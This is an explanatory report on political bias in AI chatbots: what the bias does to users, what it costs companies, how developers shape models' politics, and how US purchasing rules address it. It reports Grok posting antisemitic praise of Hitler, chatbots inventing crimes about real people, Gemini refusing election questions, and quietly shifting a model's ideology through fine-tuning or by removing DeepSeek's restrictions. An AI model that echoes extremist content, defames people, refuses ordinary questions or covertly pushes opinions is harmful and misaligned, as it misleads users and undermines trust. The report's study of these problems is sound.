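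A stronger objection is that the chatbot may replace a web search, in which case its effect is only the difference between its lean and that of the pages the voter would have read. Traditional search engines also cite sources to the left of centre, so the difference could be small, or the pages could even lean further left than the chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues compared the effects of chatbots and web search on people's knowledge and found almost no difference. The same comparison for opinions would be more informative than another experiment that compares a chatbot with no information.

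Wariness may protect people less than it seems to. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the model was trying to persuade them, but their opinions still shifted. Familiarity with chatbots also didn't reduce the effect that Aldahoul and Ibrahim measured. People may also be more willing to talk politics with a chatbot than they expect. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average.

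The best reply to the sceptics is that a small effect can matter when it reaches many people. Campaign adverts have small effects too, but in a close race both parties buy them, so much of their influence cancels out. A lean shared by several popular chatbots reaches users of every party at once without anyone paying for it, and no opposing campaign offsets it. It is also hard to notice in a single answer. Voters can discount an advert that names its sponsor, but nothing warns them when a chatbot gives three good arguments for one side and one weak argument for the other.

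This reply works only if chatbots lean the same way. Tests of recent models suggest that they often do, but there are exceptions such as Grok, and ChatGPT's memory feature moves its answers slightly towards the user's own party. If chatbots increasingly agree with whoever is asking, they would mostly reinforce existing opinions, and an average across the public would hide the effect. Most experiments so far have measured a single session. To detect either pattern, researchers would have to assign real users to chatbots with different leanings for several months and track their opinions and votes.

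## Whether political lean matters to a company's business

A political lean may cost the company selling the model very little, even if it shifts some users' opinions. Most customers want help with code, documents or search, and a programmer whose assistant fixes bugs has little reason to care what it would write about the death penalty.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, which supports this view. It attributes the low rate partly to its models and partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. At that rate, someone who gets ten answers a day would see a biased one less than once every two and a half years, which is unlikely to make them cancel a subscription.

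The rate looks less reassuring across the whole service. For every billion answers, the number showing bias could be as high as

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000

A screenshot of one biased answer can start a public scandal. Nagler's range for the political share of chatbot conversations starts at 5%. If that share of ChatGPT's answers were political, at most one political answer in 500 would be biased by OpenAI's own standard. Americans who read chatbots' answers to contentious questions have seen a political lean much more often than that.

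### What Americans see in the answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The topics included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The team then showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models, and asked whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction. In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

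On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left lean in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, so the result does not come only from conservatives' distrust of technology companies. OpenAI's models seemed to lean furthest left, with a perceived lean four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second, although it advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. On average, the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

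Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two models, where a negative number means a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and participants saw a left lean on 27 topics and none on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and participants saw a left lean on six topics, a right lean on three and no lean on 21.

The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance". Participants found these answers less biased and better in quality. They also trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived lean fell most among Republicans.

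This is the best evidence that neutrality could be worth money, but it is limited. The researchers describe the rise in Republicans' interest in using the models as modest, and people who say they might use a product may not pay for it. Grimmer told Fox Business that the team thinks perceived neutrality brings people back to a product, but the survey did not track what anyone used afterwards.

The team repeated the survey with the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok now seemed to lean furthest left and that only Gemini did not lean noticeably. Participants did not know which answers were Grok's, but real customers do, and Musk's reputation may change how they judge the same words.

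Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered neutral. Hall concludes that Americans do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. However, the same people judged both lean and quality, so they may have been less likely to call an answer biased if they liked it. This objection applies less to the experiment with the neutral instruction, because the researchers changed the answers. Brookings, by contrast, cites research in which users tended to prefer models that shared their beliefs. Both findings could be true if people dislike bias when they notice it but often miss it in answers they agree with.

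### A reputation for bias

A company can also lose trust because people hear that its model is biased, regardless of what the model writes. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who believed a common economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant talked to GPT-4.1, which was instructed to change their mind truthfully.

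Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). The model's instructions were the same for everyone, so the experiment varied only ChatGPT's reputation.

The strongest warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive. It also reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to repeat the exercise by 0.20. If responses follow a bell curve, the drop in willingness puts the average warned participant at about the 42nd percentile of the unwarned group instead of the 50th. That is a small effect, but it came from a single short message.

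Most people in the unwarned group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. This suggests that political lean does not yet matter much to most customers, and that critics still have many people to persuade.

Balanced answers may not protect a company from such criticism. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention "QuitGPT", a movement among left-wing organisers that arose partly because of campaign donations by AI companies and their executives. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reports that Anthropic faced especially strong attacks as the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI". Roytburg links the attacks to Anthropic's warnings about AI safety, its Democratic-leaning investors and its limits on some police uses. Meta's Llama 4 had scored far worse than Claude on Anthropic's test, so the models' measured behaviour does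 not fully explain the strength of the attacks.

### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

In February 2024 Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, America's founders and nineteenth-century US senators, showing some of them as people of colour. Brookings gives overcorrection for racial bias as a possible cause. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave a similar explanation. He wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

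Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and took about six months to bring the feature back, at first only for some paying users. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4% on one day soon after the pause, but recovered within a month. Nobody can tell how much of that fall the pictures caused. The missing feature and the bad publicity hurt Google more clearly.

Gemini's written answers caused trouble that month too. Hall recounts that when Gemini was asked whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society, its answer left the question to the user. Google quickly fixed this. Neutrality made the product look foolish in this case, though users may value it on questions like the death penalty.

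Grok's failure was more extreme. In July 2025 its account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed a change to the software around the model, which had restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and led it to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

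Lasting harm to xAI's business is hard to find. Within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The scandal did not shut xAI out of government work, though it may have put off other customers who never said so.

Both companies traced these failures to their own changes. The incidents show that a badly tested change to a chatbot can do more visible damage than the mild left lean that surveys detect. Neither is evidence that customers leave because of that lean.

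### Chatbots sold on their politics

If many people wanted a chatbot that shared their politics, companies could profit by selling one. Gab already offers Arya, and Donald Trump's platform Truth Social offers a search assistant called Truth Search. Musk has promised that Grok will be "politically neutral", but presents it as an alternative to "woke" AI.

Arya's answers match its brand. When Brookings asked chatbots to rate the parties from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined to answer, while Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. But Arya was unreliable. Its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions when Brookings asked each one three times, and it garbled simple options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong".

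Truth Search, which runs on technology from Perplexity, cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, but its answers still put it on the left in both of Brookings' political quizzes. Some of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. For a question about public funding for broadcasters, they included pieces on education and the Chinese Communist Party.

Grok scored further to the right on the Political Compass than in earlier testing, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

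There appear to be no public figures on how many people chose any of these chatbots for its politics. Usage figures alone would not show this, because Gab and Truth Social already have conservative audiences and X shows Grok to all its users.

The history of newspapers suggests that partisan products can make money. Hall, citing work by economists, writes that in 1870 almost 90% of urban American dailies that covered politics advertised a link to a party. Cheaper printing and professional journalism later encouraged papers to compete by reporting facts neutrally, and then cable television and the internet allowed partisan news to return.

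A chatbot is harder to sell on politics alone, because customers also expect it to write code and plan holidays. A small partisan company has to match much larger rivals at these tasks, and Arya's garbled answers suggest how difficult that is. Partisan chatbots may therefore remain a niche even if many people like the idea.

### Defamation claims

Chatbots sometimes accuse real people of invented crimes, and some of those people sue. Companies may not be able to rely on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer explain in *Can AI Libel You?* that the law does not protect text generated by a company's own AI.

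Public figures still face a high barrier because they have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. He lost in 2025, in part because he failed to prove actual malice, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures.

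Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has had more success. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Google told the site that the claims mostly concerned errors it had addressed in 2023, but the complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false reports of an assault conviction and of sexual abuse of a minor. In July 2026 the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

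Starbuck says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Calvert (2026) describes this in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* as a "sensational" way to try to prove actual malice. According to Claims Journal (2026), Adams used the same word but would not rule out the theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

The AI's supposed confession to a plot by its makers is weak evidence because Starbuck himself argues that the AI invents things. If it can invent a criminal conviction, it can also invent a plot. Google makes a similar objection to another supposed admission by its AI, that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck.

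The dates may help Starbuck more, because all 22 statements came after he had complained publicly in December 2023 and written to Google in July and August 2025. Repeated warnings make it harder for a company to deny knowing about a problem, though the court has not seen what the letters said.

At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether success is possible, so Adams's ruling does not mean that Starbuck is likely to win. Google also accepted for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that point.

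A $15 million award would be trivial for Google. The larger risks are that other people would sue, and that the exchange of evidence would expose internal discussions of how its models treat political figures. But these cases are more about accuracy than political lean. They do not show that chatbots defame conservatives more often than liberals, since the mix of claimants also depends on who chooses to sue.

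### Which products carry the risk

An ordinary political lean is probably not a material risk for coding assistants or for tools that process invoices or medical notes. Political questions rarely come up, and customers can judge the product by whether its work is correct.

Political lean is a material business risk for general chatbots and AI search, which answer questions about elections and named people under the company's own brand. The risk is greatest where a model posts to a large audience, as Grok does on X, because nobody checks the answer before the public sees it. Image generators carry a similar risk because a single absurd picture is easy to share. A news site or school that offers an assistant built on someone else's model takes on some of this risk, and usually has less control over the answers than the model's developer.

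Federal purchasing rules can make political neutrality a condition of a government contract, even for a tool that rarely discusses politics. The largest developers sell related models in all these markets, so they cannot ignore political lean even though most of their customers never ask about politics.

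## How developers shape political answers

A developer can change a model's political answers at any stage, from choosing its training text to blocking a finished reply. Changing the training text can affect everything the model learns, but it is slow and hard to target precisely. Instructions added to a finished chatbot take minutes to write, but the model does not always follow them.

### Removing or rebalancing training text

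Developers already delete a lot of web text to improve data quality. According to Ceron and colleagues, this cleaning seems to have only a limited effect on how much political content remains. A developer who wanted less political text, or a more even mixture, would need a filter designed for that purpose.

The most detailed evidence on targeted filters comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword list passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to delete, using less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version used only the keyword list and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

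The filtered models scored far lower on the removed subject, no better than chance on one test, and did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. Their scores on the removed subject stayed low even after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A chatbot with web search could therefore find political material that its developer had removed from the training text.

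A political lean is probably harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive writing. They point to other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. A political lean looks more like a tendency than a fact. The workplace advice that moved GPT-4.1 to the left contained no party politics, so a political filter could easily have let it through.

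Keyword lists also delete a lot of harmless text. In the final phase of the biology training, the list alone flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, leaving 5.0%. A list of political words could make more of these mistakes, since "abortion" appears in medical guidance and "gun" in novels.

A classifier's errors can even increase the imbalance it is supposed to remove. Ceron and colleagues' classifier found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones in a small sample from Dolma. Suppose a developer uses it to delete all political text from a collection with 200 left-leaning documents and 100 right-leaning ones. The documents it misses are

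200 × 0.19 = 38 on the left, and 100 × 0.11 = 11 on the right

There would be far less political text, but the ratio of left to right would rise from 2 to about 3.5.

To balance Dolma 3 by deletion, a developer would have to remove about 43% of the left-leaning documents. These are more often about renewable energy and affordable housing than right-leaning documents are, so the model would lose knowledge of those subjects along with the opinions. Repeating right-leaning documents would avoid that loss, but individual issues would still be one-sided even if the totals were equal.

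Changing the training text can reduce political bias, at least late in training. Models trained further on Grokipedia lost most of the preference for left-wing users that they showed after training on the matching Wikipedia articles. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing a large model trained from scratch on politically balanced text with an otherwise identical model trained on unbalanced text.

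### Written principles and character traits

Post-training gives developers more direct control, because they can reward the kind of answer they want. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a list of character traits written in the first person, with higher rewards for answers that fit the traits better. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Other traits are to discuss abortion and gun control without taking sides, to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones, and not to push people to change their views.

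The traits can conflict with Anthropic's other aims. One trait is that Claude does not write rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views or serve as propaganda. But Anthropic also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request. A persuasive essay for a gun ban meets that aim but arguably violates the trait, so whether Claude writes it depends on which one training rewards more. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

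Claude's high scores for even-handedness do not show how much the traits contributed, because Anthropic published results for its finished models but not for a version without this training.

OpenAI sets out its principles in the Model Spec. The first version, described in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours. Later versions rank instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer who builds an app on the model, then the user's. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines.

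According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model may infer from context that a user wants a different style, but should abandon objectivity only on an explicit instruction. A user who writes angrily about immigration should therefore get the same account of border policy as anyone else, perhaps in a blunter style, but can ask for the conservative case and get it. Other rules are stricter, such as one against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

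The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they do not always follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training may have learned them for the wrong reasons and fail on unfamiliar questions.

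OpenAI reported lower bias scores for its GPT-5 models, but so much else had changed between the models that the scores do not show how much the Spec contributed.

### Fine-tuning toward a chosen side

Developers and their customers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Two to three dozen pairs of instructions and answers are enough to change a model's politics, according to *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025). Fine-tuning can also teach finer distinctions than left and right. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models much better at distinguishing neighbouring ideologies, while explicit prompts added little improvement.

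The difficulty is keeping the change to the intended subject. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) measured this by fine-tuning a model on one topic and scoring it on others:

shift on another topic = political score after fine-tuning − political score before

Each score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). For example, if training a model on right-leaning answers about race moves its economic score from −0.4 to 0.1, the shift is 0.5, even though the training text contained nothing about economics.

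Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers expressing a preference for country music, none of which mentioned parties, politicians or policies. The model's score on their test of hard-right views, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.65. Models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose "right" over "left", or clockwise over anticlockwise, in questions about physical directions.

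Ordinary checks would probably miss such changes. OpenAI's moderation system accepted all the team's training sets, and nearly all the fine-tuned models scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test.

The effects of examples in a prompt are easier to contain than those of fine-tuning. When Graham and colleagues put five of the economics answers into the system prompt instead of training on them, the model's economic answers shifted nearly as far. The right-leaning examples had little effect on its answers about other subjects. A developer can therefore use a prompt as an easy preview of fine-tuning, but it may miss the worst side effects.

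Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four small open models. They fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning copies of each model on six topics, then found the neurons (the model's small computing units) whose activity differed most between the two copies. About 4% of all neurons were in this group on all six topics, and the team called them "general political neurons". When the team copied these neurons' activity from a right-leaning model into the original, the original's answers moved right on every topic.

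This suggests limiting spillover by freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning so that only the others can change. With those neurons frozen, the model still learned the intended stance, but the shift on other topics fell by only 20% on average.

### Consistency training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the Center for AI Safety tried to train a model to be both balanced and helpful. Rewarding balance alone would encourage the model to hedge, and rewarding helpfulness alone would encourage it to adopt whatever view a request suggests.

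The researchers took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model select the roughly 500 that divide left and right in American or Western politics. They made two sets of 500 prompts from these topics. One set asks how good or bad something is, such as a policy or a politician. The other asks a model to "tell me about" a topic, such as Nancy Pelosi.

A helpfulness judge scores answers to the first set from 0 to 5. Refusals and unrequested both-sides answers score low. An answer needs specific evidence to score 4, and to score 5 it must also address strong counterarguments while keeping its position. The training reward ranges from −4 for the worst answers to 2 for the best. A score of 3 earns a slightly negative reward, so even a fluent answer gets a negative reward if it lacks specific evidence.

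A second judge scores answers to the "tell me about" prompts for framing. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers on each topic, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist, both trying to seem neutral. The judge places the model's answer on a five-point scale between them. It also scores the answer's substance, and the method multiplies the two results:

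reward = value for balance × value for substance

The table gives the possible rewards, with each value in brackets.

| Framing | No real evaluation (0) | Evasive conclusion (1) | Genuine conclusion (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat one-sided (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly one-sided (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose an answer about Pelosi gives her achievements and her critics' complaints equal space, then ends by calling her a significant figure. It is balanced but evasive, so its reward is 4 × 1 = 4. An answer that weighed her record and reached a qualified judgement would get 4 × 3 = 12. A short encyclopedia-style entry with no evaluation would get 4 × 0 = 0.

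Multiplying the values works better than adding them because the model gets no reward unless its answer has some substance. With addition, an empty answer like the encyclopedia entry would get 4 + 0 = 4, the same as a substantial but strongly one-sided answer (1 + 3).

In the table, a somewhat one-sided answer with a genuine conclusion scores 6, higher than a balanced but evasive one. The method therefore trains a model to reach judgements about political topics, whereas under Anthropic's traits Claude is meant to avoid taking sides on them. A developer has to choose between these ideas of neutrality before using either method.

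The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal framing | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |
| Policy preferences (Joe Biden −9.4, Mitt Romney +9.5) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

The trained model scored better than every leading model in the comparison on both of the Center's own measures. The other rows come from tests the training did not target. The model's policy preferences moved towards the centre but stayed on the Democratic side, level with those of Claude Opus 4.7.

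Another held-out test measured how the model traded off the lives of people with different political views. Before training, its choices weighted the lives of a typical group about 28 times more or less heavily than those of moderates. After training, the difference was still about fivefold.

The comparison with leading models overstates the method's advantage, because their developers had not trained them for this test. One of the test's five request types also has the same wording as the training prompts. But the framing score also rose from 17.8% to 52.2% on requests for evidence, which are worded differently, so the model learned more than answers to familiar questions. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strictest of four graders, ranked the trained model first, with a framing score of 45.2%.

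The reference answers are a more likely source of problems. If the left-wing version is subtle and the right-wing one is crude, the midpoint between them will not be neutral, but the model will still learn it. When the researchers compared models for writing these pairs, 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were usable but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's were, mostly because its two versions were too similar. The study also covers only single answers on American or Western topics. Nobody seems to have reported how well the method works on a leading model.

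### Changing the model's activations

Developers can also alter a model's calculations while it writes an answer. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes a method for reducing a political lean by changing these activations. Researchers write pairs of opposed political statements, record the activations each statement produces, train simple classifiers to find the direction that separates the two sides, and push the activations along that direction as the model writes.

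Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, adapted this for use in many languages. A direction that separates left from right in English may not do so in Urdu, so they first aligned each language's activations with the English ones. If v is the direction of the lean and h the model's activations, the correction is

h′ = h − γv, with γ = γₘₐₓ(1 − u)

where u measures how uncertain the model is about its next word, from 0 to 1. At u = 0.2 the model gets 80% of the maximum correction, and at u = 0.9 only 10%. (As printed, the paper's formulas define v in the opposite direction, which would push the model away from neutral. This seems to be a slip.)

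In two open models with about 7 billion parameters, the correction brought average Political Compass scores close to neutral in most languages and reduced the differences between languages. An earlier version without the alignment step sometimes pushed scores past neutral.

The method's main assumption is that a confident answer is politically biased. But a model may also be confident because it is stating a fact, in which case the method would apply its strongest correction where none is needed. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may not track ideology. Their quality check measures length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it would not catch a factual error introduced by the correction. Using English as the reference could also carry a political lean from English into other languages.

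### System prompts

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's political answers, because the company only has to change some text. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude app. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to present a persuasive essay as the case that a position's defenders would make, to end the essay with opposing views or factual disputes, and to be cautious about sharing its own opinions. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompt is not foolproof.

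When the Center for AI Safety tested these instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, the framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and the helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Helpfulness may have fallen partly because Anthropic and the Center disagree about what counts as helpful. Anthropic tells Claude to add opposing views to a one-sided essay, and the Center's judges may treat unrequested caveats as hedging.

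A company may not test a prompt thoroughly because prompts are easy to change, as xAI found when restored instructions led Grok to post extremist content. Prompts can introduce a political lean as easily as remove one. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but outsiders can check this only if they can see the messages.

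Anthropic's prompt does not cover every product built on Claude. Other companies can connect to the model directly and give it instructions that reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Two apps that run on the same model may therefore answer political questions differently.

### Refusals and output filters

A developer can avoid some political mistakes by having its chatbot decline to answer. In 2024 Google made Gemini decline many questions about elections and direct users to its search engine. Such a block prevents the chatbot from recommending a candidate, but it can also deny users useful information.

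Refusing more often does not make a model fairer. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, and the lowest score for even-handedness, while Grok 4 refused almost nothing and was among the most even-handed. Refusals also create political bias when they mostly affect one side. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was willing to write protest flyers against Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

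Chinese AI companies combine several kinds of control over their models, partly to comply with Chinese law. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, where a model refuses outright, from "soft" censorship, where it gives an evasive answer. Soft censorship is harder to notice than a refusal because the user may not realise that anything is missing.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics by asking it, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For some topics, DeepSeek's service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The message appears to come from a separate filter outside the model that blocks the exchange.

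A filter of that kind would disappear when someone runs the downloaded model on their own computer, but some of R1's restrictions remain. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reviews research that found these restrictions across languages and in smaller models trained on R1's answers. Some of them must therefore come from training.

Restrictions trained into a model can later be removed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how outside groups have retrained or edited DeepSeek's R1 so that it answers political questions while keeping most of its other abilities. They could do this because DeepSeek released the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outsiders cannot change a closed model this way.

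### Settings that users choose

Companies can also leave some of the choice to users. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should be objective by default, but users can explicitly ask for another point of view, in a single request or through custom instructions that apply to later conversations. OpenAI argues that an explicit request keeps the change visible. For example, someone who asks for a socialist analysis of housing knows why the answer takes that view.

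Whether users can see a setting depends on who chose it. ChatGPT's memory can shift an answer slightly towards the user's party without the user asking, and users may never see the instructions that another company has added to its own app. OpenAI's rules let such companies customise the assistant but not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI can restrict or revoke a company's access for breaking its rules, but it would first have to notice the hidden agenda.

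Developers that offer user settings still have to choose a default. Many people will never change the settings, so the developer's choice determines most of the political answers they see.

### The methods compared

| Method | Effect on political answers | Cost | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or rebalancing training text | Uncertain for a political lean, strong for specific knowledge | Little extra computing, but later changes require retraining | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the data |
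| Principles and character traits | Probably substantial, but no published test isolates it | Staff time and repeated training | The principles, if published |
| Fine-tuning toward one side | Strong, and often spreads to other subjects | A few dozen to a few hundred examples | Usually nothing |
| Consistency training | Large gains in one small model | About 1,000 prompts, plus models to judge the answers | Usually nothing |
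| Changing activations | Near-neutral quiz scores in two small models | No retraining, but requires access to the model's internals | Nothing |
| System prompt | Noticeable, sometimes at the expense of helpfulness | Almost nothing | The instructions, if published |
| Refusals and output filters | Complete for the questions they catch | Cheap to run, but useful answers are lost | A refusal is obvious, an evasive answer is not |
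| User settings | Depends on the user's instructions | A little of the user's time | The user's own choices, but not an app maker's hidden ones |

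## Government rules on the politics of AI systems

Developers mostly decide how to shape a model's political answers, but governments have begun to intervene. The US federal government does so through its purchasing, while China makes acceptable political content a condition of offering a chatbot to the public. The European Union regulates some political uses of AI but does not require a chatbot's answers to be balanced.

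### The executive order

On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
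- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not distort their answers to serve an ideology. The order's example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The exception lets a model write a one-sided speech for an official who asks for one. Vendors can also comply by disclosure, for example by showing agencies the system prompt or their test results. It is less clear whether a company could sell the government an openly partisan model such as Gab's Arya. Publishing Arya's instructions might satisfy the rule about encoded judgements, but the model would still not be a nonpartisan tool.

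The word "intentionally" also matters because much of the lean that researchers have measured seems to come from training text and raters' preferences, and developers may not have intended it. An agency that objected to an unintended lean would have to rely on the general requirement of neutrality.

Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump gave a political reason for the order at the signing, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." The order itself argues that AI needs to be reliable because people will depend on it to learn and find information, and that a social agenda built into a model can make its answers less accurate. It cites Gemini's images of the American founders, and another model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.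 That refusal violates the standard of equal treatment, regardless of one's view of DEI.

Supporters can add that a public agency serves citizens of every party. If a benefits office or a school programme uses a chatbot that favours one side, taxpayers on the other side are paying for it.

### What vendors have to show

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set them out on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04. Agencies have to ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

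- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, its data or the whole system, such as a model card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

None of these has to include a test of the model's politics. A model card often lists test scores, but the vendor chooses which ones to publish. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests. Vought gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. He suggests that public-facing chatbots may need this closer examination, and that neutrality will matter less for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

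Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Contracts should make compliance with the principles material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB extends it. The executive order has no expiry date.

Agencies can go well beyond the minimum. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, requires bidders to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. It also provides for independent testing, including paired prompts and checks for changes over time. The letter does not yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

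### The procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for much of the federal government, so its standard contract terms apply to many vendors. It published two drafts of an AI clause in 2026 before issuing a final version.

| Text | What the contractor must do about bias | Names DEI? | Cost of removing a model after termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Supply a model that meets both principles | Yes | Vendor pays, after a reasonable time to fix the problem |
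| First draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to meet both principles | Yes | Contractor pays reasonable costs |
| Second draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" that the model meets both principles | No | Contractor pays, up to a cap set in each contract |
| Final clause, October 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | No | Contractor pays, up to 25% of the affected order |

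The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned intentional ideological judgements without the order's exception for those that users request or can see. It also gave the government the right to test models at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose.

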